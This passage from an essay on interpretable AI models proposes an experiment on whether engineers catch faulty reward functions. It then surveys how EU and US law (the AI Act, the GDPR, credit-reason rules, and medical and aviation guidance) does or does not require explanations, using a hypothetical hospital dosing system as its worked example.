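The sound reward functions are needed to show whether engineers tend to approve or reject functions regardless of quality. Suppose both groups rejected or corrected 20% of the sound functions, but engineers with trees rejected or corrected 80% of the faulty ones, compared with 50% for engineers with explained networks. The trees would then have helped engineers find faults. If the engineers with trees had instead rejected or corrected 80% of both kinds, they would only have become more suspicious. Each group would judge 240 faulty functions, so the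 margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about nine percentage points if all judgments were independent. It would be somewhat larger in practice because judgments by the same engineer tend to be similar.

The jet experiment should also check whether the content of the explanations helps the engineers who receive them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a small check of this kind, in which researchers secretly gave clinicians shuffled explanations of recommended insulin doses in ten cases. In the jet experiment, some explanations could come from a different network. If engineers found as many faults using those as using the real ones, the content of the explanations would not be what helped them.

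The time limit would show when a readable reward function is useful. If trees helped only the engineers who had two hours and software, that would be a reason to require trees for approving an agent before it flies, but not to expect a supervisor to catch a bad reward while the jet is in the air.

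## What laws and regulators require

European and US law can require a company to explain a decision, let a person overrule it, or document its model. None of the rules described here requires the model itself to be interpretable. A few might let an inspector examine a reward function, but only as a last resort.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers listed uses, such as scoring people's credit, sorting emergency patients by urgency and predicting whether someone will reoffend, so it would probably include a score like COMPAS. The second covers regulated products, such as medical devices, that need an outside body's approval before sale.

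These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that postponed them, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

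The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This requirement concerns the output rather than the calculation behind it, and a doctor can understand a recommended dose and a stated risk of side effects without knowing how a neural network produced either. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, the instructions must describe any ability the system has to provide information that explains its output, though a provider whose system has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe.

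Article 14, in the same Commission text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Awareness may not help much, since even physicians trained in AI did worse when an AI's suggestions contained errors. A European standard, EN 18229-1, is meant to turn these duties into engineering methods, but it had not yet been published in February 2026, according to VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026).

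Article 86, also in the Commission's text, gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect them significantly and, in their view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can apply even when an employee makes the final decision, but it covers only some of the listed uses. It also depends on the deployer, who may know little about the model beyond the provider's instructions. For example, a bank might be able to say that a low credit score led to a refusal, but not what lowered the score.

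Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, as the Digital Omnibus didn't postpone it. But the right it grants depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and these start to apply to the listed uses only in December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right to contest a fully automated decision that significantly affects them and to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained what this means in a 2025 case. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) describes how an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too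 low. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't given her meaningful information about the assessment.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that such a firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex model doesn't excuse the firm from explaining, according to a case-law digest from the court. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step isn't enough either, because neither is concise and intelligible. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that earlier guidelines from regulators had said only that firms didn't have to disclose the full algorithm.

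The words "actually applied" partly address Rudin's complaint that European law might accept an unfaithful explanation. If a lender fitted a decision tree to a neural network's outputs and presented the tree as the reason for a refusal, the applicant could object that the lender had never applied the tree. But the Court also suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. That would be a counterfactual explanation like those Wachter and colleagues proposed, which can leave out most of what the model does.

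Publishing a readable model wouldn't automatically satisfy the ruling, because a customer might not understand a decision tree with 20 leaves. However, the lender could easily show her the three or four tests the model actually applied to her. The ruling therefore makes readable models more convenient for lenders without requiring them.

If a firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access in such cases. Rudin wanted COMPAS published partly because secrecy kept defendants from checking their scores. Under this rule, a judge could at least examine the withheld information.

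Companies could easily avoid the right if it disappeared whenever an employee approved the result. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. These rights may change, because the EU was still negotiating proposed amendments to the GDPR when the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force.

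### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can't simply tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying what length would have been acceptable. The EU's Court of Justice requires a fuller explanation, so that people can understand how a firm used their data.

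The interpretation accepts several ways of choosing the main reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 75 and an applicant scores 55:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 32 | 30 |
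| Length of residence | 5 | 14 | 20 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 30 | 35 |

The applicant falls furthest short on income (by 12 points) when compared with people who barely passed, but on length of residence (by 15 points) when compared with all applicants. The lender could lawfully put either factor first. So even with a fully readable scorecard, the "main reason" depends partly on which comparison the lender uses.

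A neural network doesn't give separate points for each factor, so the lender has to estimate how much each one contributed. If the lender used Shapley values, and people with low incomes had also always moved recently, the notice might list length of residence as a reason even though the network had used only income. That reason would be false, and neither the applicant nor the lender would easily notice.

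In 2022, the CFPB's Circular 2022-03 told lenders that they still had to give specific reasons when they used complex algorithms, including AI, according to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

The withdrawal didn't change the regulation, and the official interpretation still requires accurate reasons. In April 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B's provisions on discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, but not the duty to give reasons, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). A lender who can't work out which factors a model used therefore still can't lawfully use that model to refuse credit. Of the rules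 described here, this comes closest to a ban on opaque models, but a lender can satisfy it with a sufficiently accurate explanation.

### Medical devices and aircraft

Guidance on medical devices also does not require models to be interpretable. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator issued joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, makers should communicate a device's intended use, its performance and, when available, its logic. The words "when available" allow for devices whose logic nobody can describe.

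US law gives some developers a reason to build readable systems. A 2016 amendment exempts software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A short decision tree would meet that condition more easily than a neural network.

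The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't apply to a fighter jet that chases another. Unmanned civil aircraft fall under separate aviation law, and Articles 13, 14 and 86 don't apply to them directly. But when the Commission writes detailed aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.

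A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes what engineers and accident investigators need to know from what a pilot needs during a flight. An investigator can spend months on a detailed explanation, but a pilot needs one brief enough to act on in time. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, so it doesn't settle what explanations should be required for an aircraft that flies itself. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

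### A hospital system that recommends doses

Suppose a European hospital buys a system that recommends doses of a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis, and a doctor approves each dose. The developer trained the system's policy, a neural network, with a reward function learned from doctors' comparisons of past treatments. No one knows that the reward function gives steady blood pressure so much weight that kidney damage barely affects the reward.

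If a patient's kidneys fail after an AI system recommends a high drug dose, Article 86 of the EU AI Act probably wouldn't give the patient a right to an explanation of that recommendation, because recommending doses isn't one of the listed uses. Sorting emergency patients is a listed use, so the same patient might have a right to an explanation of their place in the queue.

The GDPR might help if the hospital's doctors approved almost every recommendation. The patient could then argue, as in the SCHUFA case, that the recommendation was effectively the decision. That argument is uncertain, because the case was about credit scores and contracts. If it succeeded, the hospital might explain that the system used the patient's blood pressure and heart rate, and would have recommended half the dose if the pressure had been slightly higher. That explanation could be true and clear without revealing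 the fault, which lies in the goal the system learned. The patient could argue that the "principles actually applied" include that goal, but the ruling doesn't clearly establish a right to see the reward function.

The doctor would be somewhat better off once the high-risk duties applied to medical devices in August 2028. The instructions would have to describe foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of patients. If the developer had tested the system on people with kidney disease, the doctor might learn that it worked badly for them. The doctor could also reject any dose. But Article 13's list of required information doesn't include what the system optimises, so the doctor couldn't use the article to demand the reward function.

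Regulators would have to receive more information. Under the AI Act, the developer's technical documentation must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for" (Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act). For this system, the developer might write "survival and stable blood pressure". That would describe the intended goal, but the learned reward function could still encode a different one.

The authority that supervises devices already on sale can also demand the training data. If the data included the doctors' comparisons, its experts could look for cases in which doctors had accepted kidney damage. They could also fit a readable reward tree to the comparisons, but the tree might differ from the reward function that trained the policy. The authority can demand source code only if documents, data and tests have proved insufficient. Even then, the developer might argue that the reward function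 isn't part of the system's code, because the hospital never runs it.

If other reasonable checks fail, the Act lets the outside body that approves a product before sale examine "the training and trained models", including their relevant parameters. The Act as adopted in 2024 extended this power to the approval of medical devices. A learned reward function is arguably a training model, so this power is probably the clearest route to seeing it.

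But access wouldn't necessarily reveal the fault. If the reward function were a neural network, the inspectors would receive millions of weights and have to audit it by checking how it scored different treatments. They might find the fault if they thought to compare two treatments that differed only in kidney damage. If it were a decision tree with 20 leaves, a kidney specialist could see within minutes that none of its tests mentioned the kidneys.

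By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements for regulated products because other safety laws protect people at least as well. These limits could reduce the technical documentation, transparency and oversight duties for medical devices before those duties take effect.

### How far this is from a ban on opaque models

Rudin's stronger proposal would stop the hospital system's developer from selling the neural network if a readable policy performed just as well. The rules above would allow the sale even if the developer knew of such a policy.

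A regulator could try to reach a similar result through Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. If a readable policy performed equally well and let doctors catch more mistakes, choosing the network would leave a risk that the developer could have reduced. This argument seems reasonable, but it needs evidence that doctors would catch more mistakes. The developer could reply that trials and an override button had already made the remaining risk acceptable, which is the standard Article 9 sets.

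The technical documentation requirement is a little closer to Rudin's weaker proposal, under which companies would report how well readable methods perform. Developers have to describe any trade-offs they made in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements. But they don't have to train a readable alternative, so a developer who had never tried a decision tree would have no comparison to report. The description also goes to regulators rather than to hospitals or the public.

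Consumer groups mainly worry that people will receive explanations they can't use. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the information people get under Article 86 must enable them to challenge a decision effectively. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the new right is unlikely to have much practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR's older right. The hospital case supports this criticism, because the patient may not be covered by either right even though the dose could kill them.

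Others think the law already requires too much. Babic and colleagues feared that a duty to explain would push developers away from the complex models that do best on medical images. The European Commission had a more practical concern when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, because its consultations had revealed problems that could keep important parts of the Act from taking effect properly. That is a fair reason to delay duties whose technical standards aren't ready, but the delay could leave patients with less protection. If a private hospital's supplier put the dosing system on the market in July 2028, the system could avoid the new duties for as long as its design didn't change significantly.
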